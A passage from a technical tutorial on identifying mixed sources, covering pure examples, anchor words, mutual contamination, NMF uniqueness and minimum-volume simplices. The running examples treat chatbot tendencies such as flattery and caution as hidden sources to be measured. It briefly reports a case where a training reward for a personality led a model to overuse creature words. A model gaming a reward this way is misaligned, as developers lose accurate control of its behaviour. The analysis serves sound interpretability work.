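and the columns of H*C are non-negative and sum to one. Every archetype is thus a weighted average of the true sources. It can equal a true source only if the data contain a pure example of that source.

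Alcacer and colleagues see this limit as an advantage because every archetype remains a plausible example. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, which learn directions for describing a network's activations, use the same limit to make results more stable between runs. The limit is a drawback for unmixing if the true sources lie outside the data. A relaxed version lets the columns of C sum to anything between 1 − δ and 1 + δ for a small δ, so the archetypes can lie slightly outside the data.

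### When nothing is pure

Bioucas-Dias and colleagues call the pure-pixel assumption a strong requirement that many datasets may not meet, and Rasti and colleagues write that real images often lack pure pixels for some sources. *A Fast Hyperplane-Based Minimum-Volume Enclosing Simplex Algorithm for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2015) cites retinal images, where the materials may be too intimately mixed for any pixel to be pure. A chatbot could easily be another such case, because if training has made it a little cautious everywhere, its flattery is mixed with caution in every context.

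Suppose the developer has six contexts, each a 60/40 mixture of two tendencies, covering every pair in both orders. SPA first picks the context with 60% flattery and 40% caution, because its rates, (0.62, 0.38, 0.16), have the greatest squared length, 0.55. It then picks 60% doubt and 40% caution, with rates (0.14, 0.50, 0.46). The third step is a tie, and the rule in step 2 selects 60% flattery and 40% doubt, with rates (0.58, 0.18, 0.40).

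SPA then returns these three mixtures as sources. The first looks like a tendency to agree with 62% of false claims and refuse 38% of requests, but no such tendency exists. The recovered triangle covers 24% of the area of the true one. N-FINDR would do little better, because the largest triangle with its corners at these contexts covers 28% of the true area, and its corners are also mixtures.

In this case, the other three contexts give the error away. They lie outside the recovered triangle, and to reproduce them exactly the developer would need negative weights:

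| Context | Weight of first pick | Weight of second pick | Weight of third pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% caution, 40% flattery | 1.17 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| 60% doubt, 40% flattery | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 60% caution, 40% doubt | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

A context cannot contain −50% of a tendency, so the developer may require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The best fit for the first of these contexts is then (0.51, 0.41, 0.23), but its actual rates are (0.48, 0.52, 0.14). The refusal rate is off by 0.11, about twice the standard error for 100 runs. An error of this size in one context could be chance. If the fit is off in the same direction for many contexts, the corners are probably in the wrong place, although a missing source or a wrong mixing law can produce the same pattern. If the corners are wrong, the developer can use methods that allow sources outside the data, such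 as minimum-volume methods.

However, a good fit does not show that the picks are pure. Suppose three contexts lie at the corners of the smaller rival triangle from the three-tendency case, and all the others lie inside it. SPA would return those three mixtures as the sources and fit every context perfectly with non-negative weights.

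## When no example is pure but some outcomes have a single source

Searching for corners among the examples fails if every example is a mixture of sources. The developer may still find a pure outcome, which is a measurement that only one source can make non-zero. A pure outcome is a corner among the rows of X, just as a pure example is a corner among the columns.

Suppose the developer adds a fourth test to the three-tendency case. The user submits a blank page, and the test records how often the model praises the writing. Flattery alone gives a rate of 0.6, while caution and doubt never lead to praise. Medical questions contain 50% flattery, so the model praises the blank page 30% of the time in that context. If it does so 12% of the time with legal questions, these contain 20% flattery. In general, if only source k can produce outcome i, then for every example n

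x_in = w_ik h_kn,

so row i of X is row k of H times a constant.

The developer doesn't know that the constant is 0.6, so this row alone shows only that medical questions contain 2.5 times as much flattery as legal questions. But if caution and doubt also have pure outcomes and the contexts vary enough, the developer can find all three constants from the rule that the weights in each context sum to one. This gives H, and least squares then gives W.

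### Anchor words

Topic models, the classic case, describe documents as mixtures of topics. A news article, for example, may be part crime and part finance. Each topic is a list of word probabilities, and an anchor word is a word that only one topic can produce. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) suggests "gunshot" for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance. The crime topic can be identified even if no article is purely about crime, as long as "gunshot" never comes from another topic.

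A single article uses only a few of the thousands of words in the vocabulary, so its word counts are a poor estimate of its word probabilities. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) therefore pools all the articles and works with pairs of words. Its algorithm has four steps.

1. Count how often each pair of words occurs in the same article, and divide each word's counts by their total. This gives the word's companion distribution, which is the probability of each second word given the first.
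2. Find K companion distributions at the corners of the simplex, much as the successive projection algorithm does. A clean-up round then replaces each pick with the point farthest from the space spanned by the other K − 1 picks.
3. For every word i, find the non-negative weights c_ik, summing to one, with which the anchor words' companion distributions best reproduce its own. The measure of error is KL divergence.
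4. Convert the weights into topics with Bayes' rule. If p_i is the overall frequency of word i, its probability within topic k is c_ik p_i / Σ_j c_jk p_j.

Step 2 works because every occurrence of "gunshot" comes from the crime topic, so its companion distribution is that of crime alone. A word such as "fraud" can come from either crime or finance, so its companion distribution is a weighted average of the two topics' distributions. The weight c_ik is the probability that an occurrence of word i comes from topic k. Suppose "fraud" makes up 1% of all words, with weights of 0.4 for crime and 0.6 for finance. If crime accounts for 10% of all words and finance for 30%, the probability of "fraud" is 0.4 × 0.01/0.10 = 4% within crime and 0.6 × 0.01/0.30 = 2% within finance.

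Arora and colleagues tested the method on artificial documents generated from topics learned from real ones. These topics did not necessarily have anchor words, and an older version of the algorithm made errors even with unlimited data. When the researchers added an artificial anchor word to each topic, the older version's error fell to zero and the new version's fell close to zero. On real New York Times articles, the new version gave results comparable to those of Gibbs sampling, a standard simulation method, and ran at least ten times faster. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) replaces anchor words with a milder condition.

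### Subtracting one mixture from another

The same idea applies when the developer has only samples of a model's outputs from a few contexts. Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott (2019), in *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models*, study mutual contamination models, in which each sample comes from a different mixture of the same unknown probability distributions. The equation is still X = WH, but each column of X and W is now a probability distribution, so its entries sum to one. The outcomes must therefore be mutually exclusive, unlike the separate tests in the three-tendency case.

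Consider a model with two tendencies, eagerness and wariness, that answers each request with full help, partial help or a refusal. The true rates, in that order, are (0.7, 0.3, 0) for eagerness and (0, 0.4, 0.6) for wariness. Full help is a pure outcome of eagerness, and refusal is a pure outcome of wariness. The developer sees only cooking questions, which contain 80% eagerness, and chemistry questions, which contain 30%:

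| | Full help | Partial help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Chemistry | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Cooking ÷ chemistry | 2.67 | 0.86 | **0.286** |
| Chemistry ÷ cooking | **0.375** | 1.16 | 3.50 |

To recover eagerness, the developer subtracts as much of the chemistry distribution from the cooking distribution as possible without making any probability negative. The limit is the smallest ratio in the third row, 0.12/0.42 = 2/7. The subtraction leaves (0.5, 0.214, 0), and dividing by 1 − 2/7 makes the entries sum to one again. The result is (0.7, 0.3, 0), which is exactly eagerness. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call it the residue of cooking with respect to chemistry. In symbols, for distributions F and G,

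κ = min F(outcome)/G(outcome), residue = (F − κG)/(1 − κ).

In the other direction, κ is 0.375. Subtracting 0.375 of cooking from chemistry leaves (0, 0.25, 0.375), and dividing by 0.625 gives wariness, (0, 0.4, 0.6). The two shares also determine the mixing weights. The proportion of eagerness in the cooking questions is (1 − 2/7)/(1 − 2/7 × 0.375) = 0.8, and multiplying 0.8 by 0.375 gives 0.3, the proportion in the chemistry questions.

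### When an outcome is not quite pure

The residue is correct only if neither source contains any of the other. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call a distribution G irreducible with respect to H if no γ > 0 and probability distribution F satisfy G = γH + (1 − γ)F. Eagerness and wariness are irreducible with respect to each other because eagerness never produces refusals and wariness never produces full help.

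Suppose that wariness does sometimes give full help and its true rates are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). With the same mixing weights, the developer observes (0.58, 0.30, 0.12) for cooking and (0.28, 0.30, 0.42) for chemistry. The developer still recovers eagerness correctly, but the residue of chemistry with respect to cooking is (0, 0.3, 0.7). They would conclude that wariness never gives full help and refuses 70% of requests. They would also estimate the proportion of eagerness at 83% for cooking and 40% for chemistry, when the true figures are 80% and 30%.

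Nothing in the data reveals the error, because the wrong sources and weights reproduce both mixtures exactly. Subtraction always returns the two sources that are as far apart as non-negative probabilities allow. *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models* (Katz-Samuels and Scott, 2018) uses this maximum separation as an explicit rule for choosing among the solutions. The rule makes the answer unique, but it gives the true sources only if they are that far apart.

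Even pure samples of one source do not determine its share of a mixture. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) considers a known source mixed with an unknown one, and shows that any part of the known source's share can be reassigned to the unknown source without changing the mixture. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give a more general condition that still determines the share, but this condition must also be assumed.

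Particle physicists have encountered both cases. Collisions produce jets, sprays of particles that start from a quark or a gluon, and experiments can rarely isolate either kind. Metodiev and Thaler (2018), in *On the Topic of Jets*, applied the subtraction to two simulated samples with 88% and 37% quark jets. Using the number of particles in each jet as the outcome, they recovered distributions that closely matched the true ones. Jet mass works less well because, by an approximate calculation, the quark distribution contains 4/9 of the gluon distribution. Subtraction then recovers the gluon distribution but distorts the quark one. Metodiev and Thaler corrected the distortion with a value for that share taken from a simulation. Similarly, a developer who knew that one seventh of wariness looks like eagerness could recover the true rates as 6/7 × (0, 0.3, 0.7) + 1/7 × (0.7, 0.3, 0) = (0.1,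 0.3, 0.6).

Such outside knowledge is usually necessary for jets. *Pure Quark and Gluon Observables in Collinear Drop* (2022) reports that most jet measurements lack the required pure outcomes. According to *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024), physicists have not found any measurement that strictly has them, although the number of particles comes very close.

### Three or more sources

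With more than two sources, one subtraction is not enough to isolate a source. Suppose that flattery, caution and doubt each have a pure outcome and that three contexts contain them in the proportions (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The developer can subtract at most one third of the second context from the first. This removes all the caution but leaves a mixture of 80% flattery and 20% doubt.

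In this case, subtracting 25% of each of the other two contexts from the first at once leaves only flattery. But this method fails if the contexts have proportions (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The other two contexts both contain doubt and the first does not, so the developer cannot subtract any of either, and the method returns the first mixture unchanged.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues developed an algorithm called Demix for the general case. It needs at least as many mixtures as sources, and no source's weights may be a combination of the other sources' weights. It removes one source at a time:

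1. Set one mixture aside and subtract as much of it as possible from each of the others. In the first set of contexts, setting the second aside turns the other two into (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0, 0.8), which both lack caution.
2. Check that the results lack the same source. If they lack different ones, some result never produces an outcome that another does, so the largest subtractable share for that pair is zero. In that case, blend the mixtures from step 1 more heavily with one random average of them and subtract again. The closer they are to the same point, the more likely they are to lose the same source.
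3. Repeat the procedure on the results, which now contain one source fewer, until only two sources remain. The two-source subtraction separates these.
4. To find a source that an earlier round removed, average the mixtures from that round and subtract the sources already found.

Separating the sources in this case requires Blanchard and Scott's condition of joint irreducibility. Sources are jointly irreducible if no weighted sum of them with a negative weight is a valid probability distribution. With finitely many outcomes, the condition holds if and only if every source has an outcome that only it produces. For continuous measurements, the condition is weaker than requiring such outcomes. Two bell curves of equal width but different centres overlap everywhere, yet they satisfy it because the height of the farther curve divided by that of the nearer one approaches zero far out on either side.

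### Sampling error in the smallest ratio

Subtraction relies on the smallest of several ratios, which makes it sensitive to sampling error. With 100 answers from each context, the refusal ratio of 2/7 has a standard error of about 0.08. Rare outcomes cause more trouble. Suppose the developer also records 100 rare phrases, each with an expected count of five in the cooking sample. There is about a 49% chance that at least one never appears there. If that phrase appears in the chemistry sample, its ratio is zero, so the developer subtracts nothing and mistakes the cooking mixture for a source.

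Grouping rare outcomes raises the counts, but a large group may combine a pure outcome with impure ones. Komiske, Kryhin and Thaler (2022), in *Disentangling Quarks and Gluons with CMS Open Data*, found that their results got worse when the groups were either too fine or too coarse. Metodiev and Thaler left out groups with 30 events or fewer. They then chose the group whose ratio had the lowest upper error bar, so that they were less likely to pick a rare outcome with a wide error bar by chance.

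Komiske and colleagues recommend a method that uses all the data. It sorts the outcomes from those most typical of one mixture to those most typical of the other, and plots the cumulative share of one sample against that of the other. The slope of a smooth curve fitted to this plot gives one subtractable share at one end and the reciprocal of the second share at the opposite end. On real collider data, they estimated that quark jets made up 71% of one sample and 56% of another, with statistical uncertainties of about three percentage points.

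Whole answers from a chatbot rarely repeat, so a developer cannot tabulate them directly. Komiske and colleagues faced a similar problem with the full description of a jet, so they trained a classifier to tell the two mixtures apart and used its score as the outcome. With enough data, sorting by this score gives the same order as sorting by the ratio.

However, a classifier could recognise cooking questions from the names of ingredients. The ratios would then be close to zero in both directions, and each mixture would look like a source. The method requires each source to produce the same outcomes in every mixture. The developer could come closer to meeting this requirement by asking the same questions under two system prompts (standing instructions to the model), or by giving the classifier only labels for the type of answer.

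### Looking for a pure outcome in a model

One way to find outcomes that may have a single source is to look for those that are common in some contexts and almost absent in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin". This is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

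Still, one third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the prompt. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than its predecessor. So "goblin" was not a pure outcome of the Nerdy prompt. It might be closer to a pure outcome of a habit learned in training, but the word can also appear because a user asked about goblins. OpenAI found the habit's origin by examining the training process, where a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers with creature words.

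A developer can also design an outcome to be pure, as with praise for a blank page. Combining conditions may help too, since a refusal that cites a safety rule is probably a purer sign of caution than a refusal alone, although it is rarer and so harder to measure. In either case, the developer needs knowledge of the training or of the tendencies themselves to claim that no other tendency can produce the outcome, because a count of zero in a finite sample cannot establish this. The same difficulty arises in *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models* (2018) with "quasi-anchor" words, which come almost entirely from one topic. The paper guarantees exact recovery of the anchor words if there are no quasi-anchor words.

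Data can sometimes provide evidence that pure outcomes do not exist. In *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models*, Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for the existence of anchor words. They applied it to two sets of Federal Reserve monetary policy discussions and rejected the assumption for one of them.

Joint irreducibility helps to explain how such a test is possible. With three sources, all the mixtures lie in one plane, and the points in that plane with no negative probabilities form a polygon. If every source has a pure outcome, this polygon is the triangle with the sources at its corners. A polygon with four or more sides therefore shows that at least one source has no pure outcome. A triangle does not confirm that all three have one, because the true sources may lie inside it. With two sources, the region is always a line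 segment, so the data can never rule out the assumption that both have pure outcomes.

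## What non-negativity alone can settle

A developer may have no reason to assume that pure examples or pure outcomes exist. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) assumes only that no entry of W or H is negative. Sometimes that constraint is enough to determine the sources, but often it only narrows them down to a range.

### Fitting the factors

The usual form of NMF minimises the squared error

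‖X − WH‖², with W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0,

where the inequalities apply to every entry. The best-known algorithm, due to Lee and Seung, starts from random positive entries and alternates between two updates:

H ← H × (WᵀX)/(WᵀWH), W ← W × (XHᵀ)/(WHHᵀ).

The large multiplications and divisions work entry by entry, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Each fraction compares the data with the current fit. If the fit is too low where a source is active, the fraction exceeds one and the weight grows.

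Suppose that W holds the true rates for flattery and caution, and that a context mixes the two equally, so the correct weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the current weights are 0.8 and 0.2, WᵀX is (0.57, 0.485) and WᵀWH is (0.744, 0.362). The update multiplies the weights by the ratios of these entries, 0.77 and 1.34, which gives 0.61 and 0.27. Three more updates give 0.53 and 0.46.

Entries stay non-negative because each update multiplies a non-negative number by a ratio of non-negative numbers. An ordinary gradient step subtracts instead, so it can make an entry negative. But multiplication can't change an entry that is exactly zero, so the starting entries must be positive.

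The squared error never rises between updates, but the procedure can stop at a poor solution, as archetypal analysis can. Analysts therefore keep the best of several runs from different starts. Other algorithms alternate between solving exactly for W and solving exactly for H. Fu and colleagues note that these usually need fewer rounds, though each round takes more computation. They can also stop at a poor solution.

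If repeated runs of the factorization end with different errors, some of them stopped too early or at a poor solution. If they end with the same error but different sources, several answers fit equally well, and a better algorithm would not help. Gillis and Rajkó (2022) point out in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that repeated runs can reveal this problem but cannot in general find all the answers.

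### Readable parts and true parts

The singular value decomposition produces columns with mixed signs, so it can add too much of one column and cancel the excess with another. NMF can only add, so a source that includes refusals adds refusals to every context that uses it. The fit therefore favours sources that leave out whatever those contexts do not share. This helps explain why Lee and Seung found noses, ears and eyes when they applied NMF to photographs of faces. An analyst can read such a source by itself, because no other source subtracts from it.

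However, readable parts need not be the true ones. Gillis and Rajkó give an example with six measurements, six examples and four sources, in which every entry of W and H is zero or one. Two different factorisations reproduce the data exactly. The table lists the measurements that each source affects:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
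| Second answer | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4 |

Each source in the second answer affects exactly the measurements that its counterpart in the first does not affect. The two answers are equally simple, so an analyst who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

### The range of answers for two sources

With two sources, the developer can calculate every answer that non-negativity allows. Suppose that only flattery and caution are at work and that the contexts contain between 30% and 70% flattery. If t is the share of flattery, the rates for agreement, refusal and hedging are

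(0.2 + 0.7t, 0.8 − 0.7t, 0.1 + 0.1t).

The contexts cover the part of this line from t = 0.3 to t = 0.7. The two sources must lie on the same line, one on each side of the contexts, or some weight would be negative. They may lie beyond true flattery (t = 1) or true caution (t = 0), as long as no rate is negative. The refusal rate reaches zero at t = 8/7, or 114%, and the agreement rate reaches zero at t = −2/7, or −29%.

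| | Closest to the data | Truth | Farthest from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source, share of flattery | 70% | 100% | 114% |
| First source, rates | (0.69, 0.31, 0.17) | (0.90, 0.10, 0.20) | (1.00, 0.00, 0.21) |
| Second source, share of flattery | 30% | 0% | −29% |
| Second source, rates | (0.41, 0.59, 0.13) | (0.20, 0.80, 0.10) | (0.00, 1.00, 0.07) |

Any first source in its range, paired with any second source in its range, fits the data perfectly. The mixing weights are also uncertain, so in a context that really contains 50% flattery, the first source's weight can be anything from 24% to 80%. Requiring that no rate exceed one does not narrow these ranges, because agreement and refusal sum to one everywhere on this line.

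The farthest pair, in which one tendency always agrees and the other always refuses, is also the easiest to describe, so a developer might well prefer it to the true pair.

Assuming that pure examples exist selects the closest pair, and assuming that pure outcomes exist selects the farthest. Both assumptions are false here. NMF requires neither, so every pair in the range remains possible, and the one an algorithm returns depends on its starting point.

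New data can narrow the range. A context with 90% flattery would raise the lower limit for the first source from 70% to 90%. Only flattery produces praise for a blank page, so a negative share of flattery would mean a negative rate of such praise. A test that records this praise would therefore raise the lower limit for the second source from −29% to 0%. The answer is unique only when the lower and upper limits are equal for both sources. Gillis and Rajkó show that with two sources this happens only if each source has both a pure example and a pure outcome.

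Chemists have made this calculation since 1971, when Lawton and Sylvestre introduced self-modelling curve resolution. Given spectra of mixtures of two compounds, the method finds every pair of non-negative spectra that could have produced them. With three sources, the task is to find every triangle that contains the data and stays within the region where no measurement is negative. Borgen and Kowalski published a solution, but according to Gillis and Rajkó, chemists found it so hard to follow that nobody developed it further for about 20 years. Algorithms can now map the full range of solutions for up to four sources.

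### The sufficiently scattered condition

With three or more sources, the answer can be unique even if every example is a mixture. The best-known condition for this is that the mixing weights are spread widely enough.

With three sources, each example's weights can be plotted as a point in an equilateral triangle whose corners represent pure examples. The largest circle that fits inside the triangle touches each side at its midpoint. The weights are sufficiently scattered if the region they span contains this circle and extends a little beyond it. If the data included pure examples of all three sources, the region would fill the whole triangle.

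The circle reaches points where one source has a weight of 2/3. The six contexts with 60/40 mixtures, on which the successive projection algorithm failed earlier, do not qualify because no source has a weight above 60%. Six contexts with 70/30 mixtures would qualify.

For K sources, the circle becomes a ball, as *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) describes. Without the rule that weights sum to one, it becomes a cone. Let cone(H) be the set of all non-negative combinations of the columns of H. H is sufficiently scattered if

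1. cone(H) contains every vector x with x₁ + … + x_K ≥ √(K − 1)·‖x‖, and
2. cone(H) does not fit inside any rotated or reflected copy of the non-negative region, apart from copies that only reorder the axes.

The example with two sets of 0/1 sources shows why the second part is necessary. Its weights lie at the midpoints of a tetrahedron's edges. The region they span contains the ball, but it also fits inside the tetrahedron's mirror image, which gives the rival answer.

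Weights are sufficiently scattered only if their convex hull contains the ball inscribed in the simplex. Within this ball, a source's weight reaches at most 2/K, which is 20% when there are ten sources. The ball also touches every face of the simplex, where one source is absent, so each source must be missing from at least K − 1 examples. If training has made a model slightly cautious in every context, caution is never absent, and the weights cannot be sufficiently scattered however many contexts the developer collects.

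Huang and others proved in 2014 that an exact NMF is unique, up to the order and scale of the sources, if both H and Wᵀ are sufficiently scattered. Each point in Wᵀ is a measurement, with its rates under each source as coordinates. The spread of H prevents the triangle of sources from shrinking, because some examples would then fall outside it, and the spread of Wᵀ prevents it from growing, because some rates would then become negative.

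The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Gillis and Rajkó describe a case with four measurements and four examples whose weights are (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ¼, ¾) and (0, ¾, ¼). The first source's weight never exceeds ½, so the region misses part of the circle, but there is still only one NMF with three sources.

Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, but *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) shows that it is feasible for moderate sizes. With up to ten sources and ten times as many examples, the check took at most 6.3 seconds on average. A developer can apply it to the recovered W and H without knowing the true ones, because the theorem holds for any exact factorisation. If the recovered pair passes, no other non-negative pair with the same K reproduces the data. With noisy data, the check only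 shows that the approximation WH has a unique factorisation, and noise may have moved that approximation away from the truth.

### Why sources without zeros fail

Since the theorem also applies the condition to Wᵀ, each source must score zero on at least K − 1 measurements. In the three-tendency case, each tendency would need a rate of zero on at least two tests, but all nine rates are positive.

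Subtracting one tenth of doubt from flattery leaves (0.89, 0.07, 0.13). Raising the weight of doubt in every context by one tenth of the weight of flattery compensates for this. After rescaling so that the weights sum to one, the rates for "flattery" are (0.99, 0.08, 0.14), and medical questions have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new rates and weights produce exactly the same data, and none of them are negative.

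This works whenever flattery has a positive rate on every test where doubt does. If W has no zeros, it works for every pair of sources, so NMF cannot identify any of them. Pure contexts do not help unless the developer assumes that they are pure, because the fit can describe pure flattery as 90% the altered source and 10% doubt.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data with five sources. When about a third of the entries in both factors were zero, the weights NMF recovered had a mean squared error of about 0.00005. When W had no zeros, the error rose to 0.015, roughly 300 times as high.

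### Identifying some of the sources

Some sources may be unique even if the full factorisation is not. Gillis and Rajkó prove that a source is identifiable if it has a pure example and the other sources' columns are linearly independent on the measurements where that source is zero.

For example, suppose the developer adds two tests, which record how often the model cites a safety rule and how often it refers the user to an expert. Flattery never leads to either, while caution and doubt lead to both in different proportions. If one context contains only flattery, both rates are zero there, so every source the fit uses in that context must score zero on both tests. Across the other contexts, the two rates vary independently, which requires at least two sources with non-zero scores. That leaves only one of the three sources for the flattery-only context, so that source must be flattery, even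 if caution and doubt remain ambiguous.

One new test would not be enough, because a single source could account for all the non-zero scores and the other two could share the pure context.

The theorem also holds when examples and measurements swap roles. Suppose only flattery leads to praise for a blank page, and two contexts contain no flattery but have different ratios of caution to doubt. Then the relative amount of flattery in every context is identifiable, even if no context is pure. This version may be more practical for developers, since tests are easier to design than pure contexts.

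These results require some rates to be exactly zero, which a finite sample cannot confirm, just as it cannot confirm pure outcomes. Gillis and Rajkó faced a related limit with a collection of 9,394 documents. For every number of topics from 1 to 100, they could certify that the factorisation was unique, but only as a factorisation of an approximation to the word counts. The word counts themselves had a rank of at least 800, far more than the number of topics.

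### Data with negative entries

NMF cannot reproduce activations or their differences, because these can be negative. Semi-NMF keeps H non-negative but lets X and W have any sign. The analyst can fit it by alternating between ordinary least squares for W and non-negative least squares for H. The same warnings about local solutions apply.

Semi-NMF has no outer limit on the sources, because it lets their rates be negative. In the case with flattery and caution, the limits of 114% and −29% came from the rule that rates cannot be negative. Without that rule, the first source can lie anywhere from 70% upwards and the second anywhere from 30% downwards. The analyst can subtract part of any source from any other, regardless of which entries are zero, so a perfect fit with non-negative weights never identifies a source.

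The analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing among the fits. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, scale each row of H to sum to one and choose the fit with the smallest determinant of WᵀW, which is closely related to minimising volume. They prove that this rule recovers the sources if H is sufficiently scattered and no source is a combination of the others. W needs no zeros and may contain negative entries. In their noise-free test with five sources of mixed sign, the mean squared error was 0.28 for plain NMF and practically zero for this rule, which took about 50 times as long.

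Another option is to favour small values. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) studies a small network that must reproduce its input exactly from non-negative internal values, while keeping those values and its connection weights as small as possible. The paper derives a necessary and sufficient condition for this form of semi-NMF to recover the sources, up to a constant shift. Roughly, the amounts of the sources must fill out a rectangle, so that a high amount of one occurs with both high and low amounts of another. How much of the rectangle they must fill also depends on W. If two sources point in similar directions, keeping the connection weights small can blend them even when their amounts would otherwise vary enough to separate them.

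## The smallest simplex around heavily mixed data

Non-negativity often leaves a range of possible sources, and for activations it sets no outer limit on them. Minimum-volume methods select one answer by finding the smallest simplex that contains the examples and taking its corners as the sources. They don't need pure examples or pure outcomes, but the examples have to be spread widely enough. Otherwise, the method can return wrong sources that fit the data perfectly.

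### Craig's idea

Ma traces the rule to a 1994 paper by Craig on satellite images. In *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) also mention an earlier version in mathematical geology. The true simplex contains every example. If examples touch all of its faces, it cannot shrink without leaving some out, so one can hope that every other simplex around the data is larger.

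As an optimisation problem, the task is to choose sources w₁, …, w_K that minimise

volume = √det(VᵀV) / (K − 1)!, where V = [w₁ − w_K, …, w_(K−1) − w_K],

while every example remains a weighted average of the sources. For three sources, the volume is the area of a triangle. In the three-tendency case, the columns of V are flattery minus doubt, (0.8, −0.2, −0.5), and caution minus doubt, (0.1, 0.5, −0.6), which gives an area of 0.35. The larger rival triangle described at the start has an area of 0.47, so the rule excludes it. The smaller rival has an area of 0.17, and only a context outside it can exclude it.

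The rule also has a statistical argument behind it. If every possible mixture is equally likely, the probability density of an example is one divided by the true simplex's volume if the example lies inside that simplex, and zero otherwise. For N independent examples, the likelihood of a simplex that contains them all is 1/volumeᴺ, which is greatest for the smallest such simplex. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* notes this link to maximum likelihood. But a developer has no particular reason to expect a chatbot's contexts to spread evenly over all mixtures, so it is more useful to know which sets of examples determine the answer.

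### How mixed the examples may be

Lin and colleagues measure the purity of an example by the length of its vector of mixing weights. A pure example has purity 1, and an equal mixture of all K sources has the lowest possible purity, 1/√K. Medical questions, with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), have purity 0.62. For a whole set of examples, they define two levels:

- The best purity is the highest purity of any example.
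- The uniform purity is the largest r, up to 1, such that every conceivable mixture with purity r or less is a weighted average of the actual examples.

A single context of pure flattery raises the best purity to 1, but the uniform purity may still be low because it depends on how close the examples come to every source.

The best purity and the uniform purity have the same critical value, 1/√(K − 1), which is the purity of an equal mixture of all sources but one. It is 0.71 for three sources and 0.33 for ten. Lin and colleagues prove that, for noise-free data with three or more sources, a best purity above this value is necessary for the true simplex to be the unique smallest one, and a uniform purity above it is sufficient. The condition on uniform purity is equivalent to the sufficiently scattered condition on the mixing weights.

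Neither result depends on what the sources are, as long as none is a combination of the others. Multiplying the weights by W changes the volume of every candidate simplex by the same factor, so the smallest one stays the smallest. The rule can therefore also be used on activations.

The proof uses the ball formed by all mixtures with purity up to the critical value. This ball lies inside the true simplex and touches the centre of each face. Suppose that all the examples lie in the ball. If a smallest simplex around the ball is rotated about the ball's centre, it still encloses the data and its volume stays the same. With three or more sources, this gives infinitely many simplices, none larger than the true one, so the true simplex cannot be the only smallest simplex around the data.

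Now suppose that weighted averages of the examples fill the ball and extend beyond it towards every corner. In the space of mixing weights, the true simplex is one of the smallest simplexes around the ball. Every rotated copy with different corners leaves out some of the data, so the true simplex is the only one of these smallest simplexes that contains all the data.

In simulations, Lin and colleagues mixed real mineral spectra into sets of 1,000 examples and discarded mixtures above a chosen purity. The error was zero when this purity limit was above the critical value and positive otherwise.

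The theorems don't cover cases that fall between the two conditions. Suppose the developer has four contexts: pure flattery, pure caution, an equal mixture of flattery and doubt, and an equal mixture of caution and doubt. The uniform purity is only 0.61, but the true triangle is still smaller than any other triangle that contains all four.

With two sources, the critical value is 1, and Lin and colleagues prove that the method succeeds only if both sources have pure examples. This is because the smallest segment around the data ends at the two outermost examples. In the earlier case with 30% to 70% flattery, the method would therefore return two mixtures. With three sources, the segment becomes a triangle, and mixtures can touch its sides. A developer interested in only two tendencies may therefore do better by including contexts that also bring out a third.

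### A smaller triangle that also fits

With three sources, a small difference in purity can change the outcome. Suppose the developer has six contexts, one for each ordered pair of the three tendencies. Each context contains a share a of the first tendency in the pair and 1 − a of the second, where a is between ½ and 1.

The true triangle contains these contexts, but so does a rival triangle made up of all points in the same plane where no share exceeds a. The rival is an upside-down copy of the true triangle with sides 3a − 1 times as long, so its area is (3a − 1)² times the true area.

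| Larger share, a | Rival's area ÷ true area | Uniform purity | Smallest triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Rival |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.71 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | 0.73 | True |
| 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.81 | True |

At a = 0.6, the best purity is 0.72, just above the critical value of 0.71. The example therefore meets the necessary condition and still fails. These are the contexts that misled the successive projection algorithm (SPA) earlier. SPA returned a triangle that was too small to contain all of them, so the misfit could reveal the error. The rival triangle contains all six. Its corners are

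- (0.64, 0.48, 0.04), or 60% flattery, 60% caution and −20% doubt,
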